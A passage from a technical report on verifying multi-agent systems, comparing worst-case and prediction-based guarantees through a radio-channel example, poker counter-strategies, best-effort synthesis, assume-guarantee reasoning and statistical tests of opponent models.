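| They play a Nash equilibrium | heads/heads, tails/tails | player 2 wins, player 1 may not |

The designer has to add the players' goals before applying any of these tests, because a concurrent game structure doesn't include them. Bulling and colleagues do this by labelling states with payoffs, or by giving each agent a list of temporal conditions in order of preference. A designer who gets the goals wrong can end up treating a jammer as a partner.

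When a game has several equilibria, ATLP can also return "yes" even though the agents will often fail. If agent 2 is a partner, the plausible joint strategies under Nash equilibrium are "both on channel 1" and "both on channel 2". The message gets through in both, so the formula "the message gets through" is true even for the empty coalition. Yet two agents without a convention match only half the time, because each can follow its part of a different equilibrium. Bulling and colleagues describe a related problem in the coin game, where player 1 seems to control its own winnings because player 2's plausible choices depend on player 1's. They explain that a Nash equilibrium implicitly assumes that the players coordinate somehow.

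Stricter notions of rationality sometimes leave just one outcome. Bulling and colleagues discuss two players who take turns proposing how to divide a euro that loses value with each round. Every possible division is the outcome of some Nash equilibrium, but only one is the outcome of a subgame perfect equilibrium, in which play must also be an equilibrium after every possible history. If the euro loses 10% of its value each round, the first proposer gets about 53 cents. Such refinements don't help with the channels, because the channels are interchangeable.

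If agent 2 is a jammer, a single round has no equilibrium in pure strategies, and ATLP considers only pure strategies. No joint strategy is then plausible, so every formula about what agent 1 can plausibly achieve is false. A designer could mistake this for a fault in agent 1, but Bulling and colleagues give a formula that checks whether any suitable equilibrium exists. Model checking is harder for ATLP than for ATL. Its complexity ranges from $\Delta_3^P$, one level above the class for forgetful agents in PATL, to PSPACE, though it can drop to polynomial time when there are few plausible joint strategies.

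### Some equilibrium or every equilibrium

*Rational verification* starts from the same idea but leaves out the coalition. Abate, Gutierrez and colleagues (2021), in *Rational verification*, define it as checking whether a temporal property holds in some or in all equilibria of a system. Writing $NE$ for the set of equilibria and $\lambda(\sigma)$ for the path that the joint strategy σ produces, the two versions are

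$$\exists\sigma\in NE:\ \lambda(\sigma)\models\varphi\qquad\text{and}\qquad \forall\sigma\in NE:\ \lambda(\sigma)\models\varphi.$$

*Automated Temporal Equilibrium Analysis* (2020) argues that requiring a property on every path is often too strong, or even inappropriate, because rational agents will produce only some of the paths. This argument is close to the complaint about worst-case specifications.

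The choice between "some equilibrium" and "every equilibrium" matters once both radios have an off switch. If both are off, neither agent can get the message through by switching on alone, so this is also an equilibrium, even though both agents want the message to arrive. Some equilibrium therefore delivers the message, but not every equilibrium does. Requiring a property to hold in every equilibrium is safer for agents that meet as strangers, but it doesn't cover agents that follow different equilibria. The requirement is also met by any property if no equilibrium exists, so a designer should check that one does. The tool EVE from *Automated Temporal Equilibrium Analysis* can do this.

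Rational verification has to take into account every player's preferences over whole runs of the system, as Gutierrez, Najib and colleagues (2022) explain in *On the Complexity of Rational Verification*. This is much more than pATL requires, and the computation is also harder. For properties in linear temporal logic, which freely combines operators such as "always" and "eventually", ordinary model checking needs polynomial space. Rational verification is complete for doubly exponential time, as the same researchers report in *On computational tractability for rational verification*, where they call this complexity a key barrier to wider use. *Rational Verification for Probabilistic Systems*, by Gutierrez, Hammond and colleagues, extends the approach to concurrent stochastic games, the models used for PATL.

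Kwiatkowska and colleagues describe properties in which two coalitions each have their own goal. To choose among equilibria, PRISM-games looks for one with the highest sum of the two coalitions' success probabilities. For the two partners, that sum is 2, because both succeed with certainty when they use the same channel. Tossing fair coins is also an equilibrium, but its sum is 1, so the tool doesn't select it. The tool thus reports what partners could achieve if they settled on the best equilibrium, while two strangers may do no better than tossing coins. A bound on the sum also doesn't protect either coalition, since a sum of 1 can mean that one always succeeds and the other never does.

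Sometimes the rule doesn't determine which equilibrium to aim for. In the hawk-dove game, which Bulling and colleagues use as an illustration, if exactly one player is aggressive, that player gets 4 and the other gets 1. There are two such outcomes, one for each player, and both are equilibria with payoffs that sum to 5. If each player aims for the equilibrium it prefers, both are aggressive and both get 0, although either could have guaranteed itself at least 1 by being peaceful.

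A weaker assumption avoids the coordination problem. Suppose agent 1's designer knows only that agent 2 wants the message and won't use a weakly dominated strategy, meaning one that is never better than some alternative and sometimes worse. Switching the radio off is such a strategy for a willing partner, because it never delivers a message and either channel might. With that option excluded, agent 1 can again guarantee a match with probability 1/2 by tossing a coin to choose its channel, whichever channel the partner uses. This is half the probability that equilibrium analysis gives, but it doesn't depend on the two agents having the same plan in mind.

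## Can one specification require both kinds of guarantee?

A designer may want a high probability of success if the prediction is right and a lower but acceptable one if it is wrong. With β for the predicted behaviour, this combined demand is

$$\exists\sigma_A:\quad \big(\forall\sigma_B:\ P_q^{\sigma_A,\sigma_B}(\psi)\ge c\big)\ \wedge\ P_q^{\sigma_A,\beta}(\psi)\ge p.$$

The number $c$ is the minimum probability required against every opponent, and $p$ is the higher probability required under the prediction. The same strategy $\sigma_A$ must meet both conditions.

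Joining a PATL formula and a pATL formula with "and" does not require one strategy to meet both guarantees, because a different strategy can satisfy each formula. In the channel example, the fair coin makes the PATL formula with threshold 0.5 true, and "always channel 2" makes the pATL formula with threshold 0.7 true, but no single strategy meets both thresholds. Probabilistic Strategy Logic can express this requirement, but it takes more computation, as described earlier.

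### What a floor costs in the channel example

Suppose agent 1 picks channel 2 with probability $x\ge 1/2$. It succeeds with probability $0.3+0.4x$ under the prediction and $1-x$ against a jammer that knows $x$. A floor of $c$ therefore limits $x$ to $1-c$, and the best probability under the prediction is $0.7-0.4c$:

| Floor against every opponent | Probability of picking channel 2 | Success under the prediction |
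|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.70 |
| 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.54 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.50 |

No strategy can guarantee more than 0.5 against every opponent, and a strategy that guarantees 0.5 cannot benefit from the prediction. In between, each 0.1 increase in this guarantee lowers the guarantee against the predicted opponent by 0.04.

A pATL checker would miss the middle rows because it considers only pure strategies, and every pure strategy here has a floor of 0.

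In larger games, the trade-off may be a curve instead of a straight line, but the curve must be concave. If one strategy achieves the pair $(c_1,p_1)$ and another achieves $(c_2,p_2)$, the proponents can toss a private coin at the start to choose between them, and each guarantee is then at least the average of the two. So the first reductions in the floor bring gains under the prediction at least as large as those from later reductions of the same size.

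### Making up for losses later

A system that runs for a long time can sometimes take a risk and repair the damage afterwards. Bruyère, Filiot and colleagues (2013), in *Meet Your Expectations With Guarantees*, study this possibility under the name *beyond worst-case synthesis*. They consider turn-based games in which every run has a numerical value, such as a travel time or an average profit. The system needs one strategy that keeps the value of every possible run above a threshold μ, whatever the opponent does, and has an expected value above a higher threshold ν against a given random model of the opponent. (For travel times, lower is better, so the inequalities are reversed.)

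Their first example is a commuter who must get to work within 60 minutes and wants the average journey to be short. The car takes 33 minutes on average but can take more than an hour in heavy traffic. The bicycle always takes 45. The commuter does better by trying the train and, after three delays in a row, going home to take the bicycle. This plan never takes more than 58 minutes and averages about 37. It needs memory because the commuter must count the delays, whereas memoryless strategies are enough for either requirement alone.

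If the only goal were to arrive within an hour, the second requirement would add nothing, because a plan that always succeeds also succeeds under the prediction. When the worst-case guarantee is certain, the prediction matters only if the designer also cares about something else, such as the average time.

For long-run averages, the guarantee can be almost free. Suppose the average gain per step has to stay above 0 against every opponent. At each step, the system can take a safe gain of 1, or it can gamble and let the opponent decide whether it gains or loses 5. Under the prediction, the opponent grants the gain with probability 0.8, so gambling brings in 3 per step on average. The strategy of Bruyère and colleagues alternates between two phases:

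1. For $K$ steps, play the strategy with the best expected value and keep a running total.
2. If the total is positive, start again. Otherwise, play the best worst-case strategy for $L$ steps, where $L$ is large enough to make up for any possible loss, and then start again.

With $K=10$, the opponent can cause a loss of at most 50, and 51 safe steps repair it. If the prediction is right, about 3.3% of the gambling phases need a repair, and the long-run average is about 2.71. With $K=20$ and $L=101$, the share that need a repair falls to about 0.26% and the average rises to about 2.97. As $K$ grows, the length of the repair grows in proportion, but the probability of needing one shrinks exponentially, so the average approaches 3.

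The full algorithm also has to find where the system can safely play like this. It removes all states from which the opponent could force a bad average. It then looks for regions where the system can stay as long as the opponent acts as predicted, and keeps those where the system can also meet the worst-case threshold against any opponent who uses only predicted actions. If the opponent takes an action with predicted probability 0, the system switches to its worst-case strategy, which does not lower its expected average under the prediction.

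The system can meet the guarantee with little sacrifice because temporary losses don't count in a long-run average. With $K=1{,}000$, an opponent could make the system lose 5,000 before any repair began, and the average would still end up positive. Larger values of $K$ keep improving the expected average, so there is often no best strategy with finite memory. A designer who cares how large a temporary loss gets has to limit it separately.

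Deciding whether a suitable finite-memory strategy exists is in NP ∩ co-NP for long-run averages, the same class as the worst-case problem alone. For travel times, each separate problem can be solved in polynomial time, but the combined problem is NP-hard. Bruyère and colleagues give an algorithm for the combined problem that is fast when the numbers in the model are small. They also mention later work on infinite-memory strategies, which can do strictly better for long-run averages, and on *percentile queries*. These queries set probability requirements for several quantities at once, which makes bad runs unlikely under a random model but doesn't rule them out.

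### Trusting a prediction only in part

Poker researchers have worked on combining both guarantees in two-player games where one side's gain is the other's loss. They measure the floor relative to the value of the game, which is the most a player can guarantee. A strategy is *ε-safe* if its worst case is at most ε below that value, so a floor of 0.4 in the channel example corresponds to ε = 0.1. Johanson, Zinkevich and Bowling (2007), in *Computing Robust Counter-Strategies*, report that finding the best ε-safe response to a model of the opponent is infeasible even for moderately large games. They propose a method that avoids the direct search.

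Their *restricted Nash response* is the player's equilibrium strategy in a modified game where the opponent must follow the model with probability $w$ and can otherwise do anything. *Adapting Beyond the Depth Limit* (2025) describes this as an ordinary game that begins with a chance move only the opponent can see, so existing game solvers can handle it. At $w=0$ the player gets a worst-case strategy, and at $w=1$ a best response to the model.

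Johanson and colleagues prove that every restricted Nash response is a best response to the model among all strategies that are at least as safe. Suppose such a response, $\sigma$, has a worst-case payoff exactly ε below the value of the game. It is a best response to a mixture of the model and the opponent that harms $\sigma$ most. Any other strategy whose worst case is at most ε below the value does at least as well as $\sigma$ against that opponent. If it also did better against the model, it would do better against the mixture, which contradicts $\sigma$ being a best response to the mixture.

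One can also bound the risk by the gain. Write $G$ for the amount by which $\sigma$ beats the value of the game against the model. The player could have secured the value against any mixture, so $wG-(1-w)\varepsilon\ge 0$, which gives

$$\varepsilon\ \le\ \frac{w}{1-w}\,G .$$

With $w=1/2$, the player never risks more than it stands to gain if the model is right. *Continual Depth-limited Responses for Computing Counter-strategies in Sequential Games* (2021) tested a related method on Leduc hold'em, a very small version of poker, and found that the risk at this setting rarely reached a tenth of the gain.

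The weight $w$ can be awkward to use, as the channel example shows. Agent 1 maximises $w(0.3+0.4x)+(1-w)(1-x)$ for $x\ge 1/2$. The best strategy is the fair coin if $w$ is below 5/7 and "always channel 2" if $w$ is above 5/7. At exactly 5/7, every $x$ from 1/2 to 1 is equally good, so a solver could return any of them. A designer who wants a floor of 0.4 would do better to add it to the optimisation as a constraint, or to mix the two extreme strategies.

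The trade-off in poker is much more favourable. Johanson and colleagues tested their method on two-player limit Texas hold'em, counting winnings in thousandths of a small bet per hand. A player who always folds loses 750. They built models of seven programs, typically from five million observed hands each, and computed both kinds of response. For the restricted responses, they chose $w$ so that ε was about 100. The table gives results for four of the programs, with the worst result each response had against any other program in the tournament:

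| Program modelled | Win by a near-equilibrium player | Win by the best response | Best response's worst result elsewhere | Win by the restricted response | Restricted response's worst result elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PsOpti4 | 36 | 137 | −231 | 85 | −23 |
| A60 | 93 | 2,170 | −701 | 582 | −45 |
| A80 | 41 | 1,048 | −557 | 293 | −29 |
| S1399 | 68 | 118 | −109 | 112 | −24 |

Each best response did very well against the program it was computed for and badly against most others. Even A60, which can lose more to some opponents than a player who always folds, beat every best response except the one computed against it. The restricted responses gave up some of the winnings, sometimes a large part, but lost little against other programs.

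But the worst results in the table come from a handful of programs that were not trained to beat these strategies. The ε of 100 is the worst case only in a simplified game, which has about 6.5 billion states and treats many different hands as identical. Johanson and colleagues note that a strategy may be more or less exploitable in the full game, which has about $9\times10^{17}$ states. They therefore have evidence that the strategies are robust in the full game, but no proven limit on how much the strategies can lose.

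The value of the game is also less informative when the other players are not enemies. For general games, Damer and Gini's *Safely Using Predictions in General-Sum Normal Form Games* lets the designer set a confidence in the prediction and a safety margin for the worst case. *Safe Equilibrium* (2022) suggests assuming that each opponent either behaves as predicted or plays a best response for itself. That covers rational opponents, but it guarantees no minimum payoff against one who would accept a loss to cause harm.

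### Checking the strategy that will be played

The floor of a given strategy does not depend on the prediction. Li and Huang (2026), in *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits*, use this fact to build a player that checks its own strategy before every change:

1. Play an equilibrium strategy and count the opponent's actions.
2. Treat a frequency as a weakness only when its confidence interval lies clearly outside the range expected in equilibrium.
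3. Compute a restricted response to a cautious model of the confirmed weaknesses.
4. Compute how much the most harmful opponent could win against this complete strategy. Play it only if the loss stays within a fixed budget.

Because step 4 doesn't use the model, a wrong prediction can reduce the winnings, but not below the floor. In Leduc hold'em, step 4 takes about three milliseconds, compared with 6.6 seconds for step 3.

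With a budget of 0.15 chips per hand, the player won 0.209 chips per hand more than the equilibrium strategy, averaged over 24 scripted opponents. A player that knew every opponent exactly would have won 1.169 more. Li and Huang also tried tossing a coin before each hand to choose between the equilibrium strategy and a full best response to the same model. This won about as much, 0.227, but its worst case was a loss of 2.04 per hand, almost 14 times the budget. So mixing a safe strategy with a risky one, which is optimal in the channel example, can be a very poor way to improve performance in a richer game.

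The researchers also tested opponents who adapt, including one that showed a clear weakness and later switched to the most harmful response. Against that opponent, the player lost 0.009 chips per hand, while the same player without a budget lost 1.25. These tests are more evidence that the software works than that the theory is correct, since the floor follows from step 4 by definition.

The method makes the player cautious. Among 12 opponents whose mistakes were small and spread over many situations, the player found enough evidence to act against only one within 800 hands, and against seven within 5,000. The method also needs an exact worst-case calculation, which is easy for Leduc hold'em, with its 288 decision situations, but infeasible for a model of a busy road.

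### Risking only what the opponent has given away

A budget of 0.15 per hand allows an expected loss of up to 120 chips over 800 hands. Sam Ganzfried and Tuomas Sandholm set a stricter requirement, that the player should exploit its opponent without ever risking the value of the game in expectation. According to *Safe Opponent Exploitation For Epsilon Equilibrium Strategies* (2023), their algorithms track "gifts", the amounts the opponent has given away through its mistakes, and use them to decide how much the player can risk.

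This is impossible in the channel example. While agent 1 tosses a fair coin, it succeeds with probability 1/2 whatever agent 2 does, so agent 2 cannot make a mistake that adds to the account, and lucky successes don't count. If agent 1 doesn't toss a fair coin in some round, a jammer that knows its strategy can pick the worse channel for agent 1 in that round and toss fair coins in all others. Agent 1's expected total is then below half the number of rounds. Tossing a fair coin in every round is therefore the only strategy that never risks the value, even against an opponent who has used channel 2 in 70% of a million rounds.

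If the jammer has a third action, a pause, during which the message gets through on both channels, agent 1 can still guarantee only 1/2. But if the jammer pauses while agent 1 is tossing coins, agent 1 succeeds for certain, which puts it half a message ahead of its guarantee. It can then risk one round of "always channel 2". Even if that round fails, agent 1 has one success in two rounds, which is what it could have guaranteed.

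The impossibility also disappears if the designer accepts a small fixed loss over the whole mission. Suppose agent 1 always uses channel 2 until its successes fall ten below half its attempts, and then chooses by coin toss in each remaining round. Over 10,000 rounds, it can expect at least 4,990 successes against any opponent. If agent 2 picks channel 2 independently with probability 0.7 each time, agent 1 can expect about 7,000, because the probability that it ever falls ten behind is below one in ten million. Agent 1 can therefore get nearly the full benefit of both the prediction and the floor over a long mission, although it must choose between them in a single round.

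### Standards for agents that learn

Powers and Shoham, in *New Criteria and a New Algorithm for Learning in Multi-Agent Systems*, turn this idea into a specification for agents that play the same game many times. They require three things of the agent's average payoff:

- **Targeted optimality.** Against any opponent from a chosen class, the average comes close to that of a best response.
- **Safety.** Against every other opponent, it comes close to the worst-case value or exceeds it.
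- **Compatibility.** Against a copy of itself, the agent does about as well as in some Nash equilibrium that no other equilibrium improves on for both players.

The agent must meet these standards with high probability after a number of rounds that grows only polynomially with the precision required. The chosen class serves as the prediction, but the designer doesn't have to say in advance which member the agent will meet.

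Suppose agent 2 in the channel example wants the message to arrive. Under the standards, agent 1's rate of successful delivery must then approach 0.7 with a partner who picks channel 2 with fixed probability 0.7, at least 0.5 with any partner, and 1 with a copy of itself. Neither PATL nor pATL has a requirement like the last one. It addresses the problem of separately built agents that need a common convention, but only when those agents run the same program.

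Powers and Shoham give an algorithm for playing against opponents who choose their actions from the same distribution in every round. It first explores, then settles on the approach that seems to suit its opponent, and returns to the worst-case strategy whenever its average score falls too low. They tested it in a tournament with a large collection of games and 200,000 rounds per match. Against every opponent except itself, it scored higher than its rivals did.

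All of these guarantees concern averages. An opponent can behave well until the agent trusts it and then cause one serious failure, which hardly changes an average over 200,000 rounds. The guarantees are suitable when a failure means a lost message or a small payment, but not when it means a collision.

### When no floor is possible

If agent 2 can switch its radio off, the highest floor is 0, so the combined demand requires only success against the predicted opponent. *Symbolic LTLf Best-Effort Synthesis* (De Giacomo, Parretti and Zhu, 2023) describes a weaker requirement for such cases, which is that the agent should at least avoid strategies that prevent it from completing its task.

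Aminof, De Giacomo and Rubin made this precise. One strategy *dominates* another if it succeeds against every opponent behaviour that the other does, and against at least one more. A strategy is *best-effort* if no other strategy dominates it. In the channel example with an off switch, "channel 1" and "channel 2" both dominate never transmitting, because each succeeds against some behaviour of agent 2. Neither channel dominates the other, so both are best-effort.

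An equivalent test applies to each situation that can arise while the agent follows its strategy. In each one, the strategy may succeed whatever the opponent does, succeed only against some opponent behaviour, or be certain to fail. A best-effort strategy always achieves the best of these three outcomes still available. As *LTLf Adaptive Synthesis for Multi-Tier Goals in Nondeterministic Domains* (2025) points out, the agent therefore enforces the goal if the other agents' actions bring it to a point where it can.

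Conventional synthesis reports failure when no strategy guarantees the goal. A best-effort strategy always exists, and if some strategy does guarantee the goal, the best-effort strategies are exactly the ones that guarantee it. For goals in linear temporal logic over finite runs, finding a best-effort strategy takes time doubly exponential in the length of the goal. *LTLf Best-Effort Synthesis in Nondeterministic Planning Domains* (2023) gives an algorithm for planning problems and concludes from experiments that returning a best-effort strategy instead of reporting failure is feasible in practice.

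The best-effort requirement is weak because it ignores how likely each behaviour is. A strategy that works only against one bizarre opponent can be best-effort if no other strategy works against that opponent. Predictions add the missing probabilities, and best effort in turn can separate strategies that score equally under a prediction. Suppose the prediction says that agent 2 is certain to use channel 2. A radio that sends on channel 2 and a radio that sends on both channels at once then both score 1 under pATL, although the second also works if the prediction is wrong. Requiring best effort rules out the first radio. A mixed prediction that gives every opponent strategy a positive probability rules out dominated strategies automatically, because the strategies that dominate them score higher.

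### Separate standards for safety and performance

So far the floor and the prediction have mostly applied to the same goal. A designer can instead apply them to different goals, as the commuter does with the deadline and the average time. The floor then covers what must never happen, and the prediction covers what the system is for:

$$\exists\sigma_A:\quad \big(\forall\sigma_B:\ P_q^{\sigma_A,\sigma_B}(\Box\,\mathit{safe})\ge c\big)\ \wedge\ P_q^{\sigma_A,\beta}(\Diamond\,\mathit{done})\ge p.$$

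For example, a kitchen robot would have to avoid anyone standing still, no matter how people behave, but would have to finish the soup only if its partner behaves roughly as expected. Dividing the requirements this way removes the main objection to worst-case specifications in cooperative settings.

When $c=1$, the computation is also easy. The ATL algorithm for "always safe" finds all states from which the proponents can keep the system safe forever. In each of these states, the designer keeps only the joint actions that lead to another such state whatever the opponents do. Every strategy that guarantees safety uses only these actions, so the restriction excludes none of those strategies. Adding the prediction turns the restricted game into a Markov decision process, and a linear program finds the best performance in it. Both steps take polynomial time, and a pure memoryless strategy is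 enough.

If $c$ is below 1, the steps can no longer be treated separately, because the proponents may take some risks, and how much they can risk later depends on how much they have already risked.

The design has a problem when safety depends on other agents. For example, the vehicle specification from the beginning of this report requires a safe stop with probability 0.99 whatever other road users do. On a two-way road, an oncoming driver can swerve into the vehicle's lane at the last moment. If the model includes that action, no moving vehicle meets the specification, and a parked one may not either. The specification can be satisfied only because the model excludes such behaviour.

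Suppose a robot and a person carry a heavy load past other people, and the load falls if either lets go. The person is predicted to let go without warning on one trip in a thousand. Under that prediction, the load stays up with probability 0.999, but in the worst case the probability is 0. Requiring any positive worst-case probability therefore forbids the robot to lift the load. This is right if the person may be malicious, but otherwise it stops the robot from doing a job that would almost always go safely.

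A designer who rejects this answer has to weaken the safety demand. One way is to require only what the robot controls, for example that it never lets go first. This is easy to guarantee, but it only determines who is to blame if the load falls and doesn't protect the people below. Another way is to guarantee safety only if the person's behaviour stays within assumed limits. If the person always gives two seconds' warning before letting go, and the robot can lower the load in that time, the load never falls, however often the person wants to stop.

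The second approach puts a prediction back into the safety requirement, though a much weaker one. It assumes only that the person never lets go without warning, however often they let go. The designer can sometimes ensure this warning by fitting the person's handle with a clamp that opens two seconds after they release it. The guarantee then depends on the clamp, which an engineer can test before anyone lifts the load, rather than on what the person decides to do.

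## How can a prediction about other AI agents be justified and monitored?

When two robots carry a heavy load together, an engineer can test the clamp before the lift. If the second robot comes from another company, the engineer needs a comparable reason to believe that it won't let go without warning. That reason can come from a proof about the robot's program, records of its past behavior, or checks while the two robots work together.

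### Verifying the neighbours

Predicted-opponent guarantees don't combine the way worst-case guarantees do. Suppose two vehicles from different companies meet at a junction, and each has to cross within ten seconds without a collision. Each company predicts that the other vehicle will yield nine times in ten. Under pATL, driving straight on then succeeds with probability 0.9, so both companies install that strategy, and the vehicles collide every time they meet. Both companies checked their formulas correctly, but their predictions were wrong because neither vehicle ever yields.

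Assume-guarantee reasoning is meant to prevent this. An engineer first proves that a component works if its neighbours satisfy an assumption, and then proves that the neighbours do satisfy it. The reasoning becomes circular if done carelessly. For example, suppose two programs each send a message only after receiving one from the other. Each program will eventually send a message if the other does, but both wait forever once they are connected.

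Jamroga, Kurpiewski and Mikulski (2025), in *Towards Assume-Guarantee Verification of Abilities in Stochastic Multi-Agent Systems*, propose several schemes of this kind for PATL. They describe each agent by a module, which has its own variables and can also read some variables of other agents. One of their simpler schemes shows that a coalition C can achieve a goal ψ with probability at least ρ:

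1. For each member $i$, write down an assumption $A_i$ about the agents around it and a goal $\psi_i$ about its own variables. Find a strategy $\sigma_i$ that achieves $\psi_i$ on every path on which $A_i$ holds.
2. Take the modules of all agents within $k$ links of $i$, where two agents are linked if one reads the other's variables. Check that every run of these modules satisfies $A_i$.
3. Put the strategies $\sigma_i$ into the full model and leave the agents outside C free. Check that ψ has probability at least ρ whatever those agents do.

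For example, a courier robot must go through an automatic door to reach a hospital ward. The assumption is that the door keeps opening from time to time, and $\psi_i$ is that the robot eventually reaches the ward. The full goal ψ might be that the robot arrives before its battery runs out, which also depends on chance. Only step 3 uses probabilities.

Step 2 prevents circular reasoning because it checks the neighbours' modules on their own, without assuming that agent $i$ does its part. It correctly fails in the message example because the second program has a run in which it never receives anything and therefore never sends.

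Step 2 also considers everything that the modules of partners inside the coalition allow, not just the strategies those partners will use, so the scheme can fail to prove a true formula. A more general version treats groups of partners together. Jamroga and colleagues show that some grouping always works, but the group may have to be the whole coalition, which leaves the problem undivided.

Logically, step 3 would be enough by itself, since it tests a complete set of strategies against everything the other agents can do. The first two steps are still useful because they help to find those strategies one agent at a time, and finding strategies takes the most computation. The scheme is also useful because it remains valid for agents with memory and partial information, where no algorithm can decide the general problem. But step 3 requires a model of the whole system, which assume-guarantee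 reasoning is normally meant to avoid. Jamroga and colleagues point out that methods for dividing up this kind of check already exist.

They argue against a more direct scheme that would combine the agents' separate probabilities. In their counterexample, each of two agents can reach its own goal with probability 0.9 against the most damaging response, but no path reaches both goals. This is impossible under the definition of PATL, because worst-case guarantees combine, so the two agents together would reach both goals with probability at least 0.8. The counterexample would work if each 0.9 held only against a prediction, as it does at the junction.

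The scheme has two limits as a way to justify a prediction. First, its assumptions describe which behaviour can occur, not how often. A door with a timer passes step 2, but a door that opens with probability 1/2 each minute fails, because in one possible run it never opens, even though that run has probability 0. A proof of this kind can therefore support a claim about what the neighbours will never do, or will always do eventually, but not a probability such as 0.7. Second, the scheme requires the neighbours' complete modules, which another company may not want to share.

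### Estimating behaviour from records

Without access to the other agent's program, a designer can count what it does. Let $p$ be the true probability of an action and $\hat p$ its frequency in $n$ independent observations. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in statistics, states that

$$\Pr\big(|\hat p-p|\ge\varepsilon\big)\ \le\ 2e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}.$$

For an error below 0.05 with 95% confidence, this gives $n=738$. In the channel example, 738 observations with a frequency of 0.7 would justify a guarantee of 0.65 for "always channel 2", as long as agent 2 keeps behaving the same way. Halving the error takes four times as many observations.

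A behavioural prediction needs such an estimate in every state. With 100 states and two actions in each, 95% confidence in all the estimates at once takes about 1,660 observations per state, and some states may rarely occur. Long tasks can need far more observations. An accuracy of 0.0001 per step keeps the loss over 100 steps below 0.01, but by Hoeffding's inequality, reaching that accuracy takes about 184 million observations of a single action.

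Testing the finished system often takes less work. If a designer runs a controller with the real agents 738 times, the share of successful runs is within 0.05 of the true probability of success with 95% confidence, however many steps each run has. The test doesn't need a model of the other agents, but its result applies only to the controller tested.

When failures are rare, it is more useful to calculate an upper bound on the failure rate from a run of trials without a failure. If the failure rate is $r$, the probability of $n$ trials without a failure is $(1-r)^n$, which drops to 0.05 when $r$ is about $3/n$. So after 300 trials without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 0.01. Showing with the same confidence that failures happen less than once in a million trials takes about three million trials without one.

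This bound never reaches 0, so records alone can't show that an action is outside the support of the opponents' behaviour. In the waiting example, suppose the opponent has made agent 1 wait 1,000 times in a row. The data are compatible with any probability of letting it through from 0 to about 0.003, so we can't tell whether agent 1 will never get through or is certain to get through eventually. Seeing agent 1 get through once would settle the question, provided the opponent's behaviour is fixed.

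Both calculations assume that the observations are independent and that later behaviour follows the same distribution. Watching one radio for 738 rounds gives almost no information about how many other radios are stuck on channel 1, because it counts as only one observation of the population of radios. In *Are You Doing What I Think You Are Doing?*, Albrecht and Ramamoorthy (2019) consider such assumptions unlikely to hold when agents interact, since each agent's behaviour can depend on the whole history of the interaction. The assumptions also fail if an agent changes its behaviour in response to the new system's release.

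### Testing a model during operation

A system can also compare the prediction with what the other agents do after release. Ordinary Bayesian updating is not enough for this because it only shows which candidate model fits best. If all the candidates are wrong, one can still end up with nearly all the probability.

Albrecht and Ramamoorthy therefore test a single model, without needing an alternative to compare it with. Their algorithm works as follows:

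1. After each step, record the other agent's action. Also draw an imaginary action from the model's prediction for that step.
2. Score the real and the imaginary sequence against the predictions. One of the scores takes the probability that the model gave to each action, divides it by the probability of the most likely action, and averages the results.
3. Draw more imaginary sequences, typically 50, and score them in the same way. They show how much the scores vary when the model is right.
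4. Reject the model if the real sequence differs from the imaginary one by more than this variation can plausibly explain.

The model can use the whole history to predict different probabilities at each step. Counting how often an agent uses each channel would miss much of the information in that history. For example, an agent that alternates between two channels and an agent that chooses by tossing a fair coin use each channel about equally often, but only the first agent's next move can be predicted from its last one.

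The researchers first ran 1,000 simulated interactions of 10,000 steps each, using agents that act at random and never react to anyone. With most combinations of scores, the test was correct at nearly every step, and each update took less than ten milliseconds. A score based only on action frequencies did very badly at recognising wrong models, because these agents' action frequencies all even out in the long run.

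When the modelled agent adapts to the other player, the test seldom rejected correct models but missed many wrong ones. The test is passive, so if the model is wrong only about how the agent would respond to an action the system never takes, the records contain no evidence of the error. Accuracy improved considerably when the testing agent acted at random, because this provoked more of the other agent's behaviour. In a real system, random actions can be expensive or dangerous. An agent that follows the model until a particular moment and then does harm will also pass every test before that moment.

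The reported accuracy is the share of steps at which the test was right, not the chance that it ever raises a false alarm. The algorithm approximates the usual p-value by a ratio of two densities and rejects the model if the ratio is below 0.01. For a normal distribution, a correct model would be rejected at about 0.24% of steps, or 24 in 10,000 on average. A system that permanently changed its strategy at the first rejection would therefore often do so even when the model was correct.

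Waiting for stronger evidence delays the alarm. Suppose agent 1 always uses channel 2 and wants at most a 1% chance of a false alarm in 10,000 rounds. It can sound the alarm after agent 2 picks channel 1 in 12 consecutive rounds, because such a streak is very unlikely if agent 2 picks channel 1 with probability 0.3. A jammer that moves permanently to channel 1 stops 12 messages before the alarm. If agent 2's probability of picking channel 2 instead drifts from 0.7 to 0.6, a test designed for this change takes roughly 600 rounds to detect it at a similar false-alarm rate. By then agent 1 has lost about 60 messages to the drift, more than it loses to the jammer's abrupt change.

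### When a wrong model is good enough

A wrong model doesn't always lead to a wrong decision. In the channel example, agent 1 chooses channel 2 whether it predicts that agent 2 will use that channel with probability 0.6 or 0.9. Albrecht, Crandall and Ramamoorthy (2015), in *Belief and Truth in Hypothesised Behaviours*, work out when an agent that plans with wrong hypotheses still completes its task.

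One of their examples is very close to the channel game. Agent 2 alternates between the channels, starting with channel 1, and agent 1 has to match it once. Agent 1 considers two hypotheses, that agent 2 always uses channel 2 or that it repeats the pattern 1, 2, 2. Both are wrong about half the time, but both correctly predict channel 2 for the second round, so agent 1 succeeds by then. If its only hypothesis were that agent 2 alternates starting with channel 2, agent 1 would pick the wrong channel in every round and never succeed.

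The researchers call the second set of hypotheses *critical*. The agent gets stuck in a part of the model where it believes that its actions can complete the task, although only other actions would. To state their results, they compare the agent with an informed agent that knows how the others behave:

| What the agent with wrong hypotheses achieves | What has to be true of its actions |
|---|---|
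| some chance of completing the task, if the informed agent has one | each action it picks really can lead to completion |
| certain completion, if the informed agent completes the task for certain | it only moves to states that the informed agent might move to |
| the same probability of completion | it only picks actions that the informed agent might pick |
| the same probability of completion within any deadline | its transitions match the informed agent's in probability |

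The first three rows also require that the hypotheses are not critical, and the third assumes that the agent has no preference for finishing early. The last condition is a *probabilistic bisimulation*, which existing algorithms can check efficiently.

All these conditions refer to the true behaviour of the other agents, which the designer doesn't know. The designer can still check the conditions against a list of behaviours that seem possible, to find out which prediction errors would matter. Adding a hypothesis that learns from observation also helps, because the agent eventually escapes the trap if that hypothesis is guaranteed to learn the true behaviour. But the results cover only whether the agent completes its task, not what damage it does on the way.

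### What a fallback strategy cannot repair

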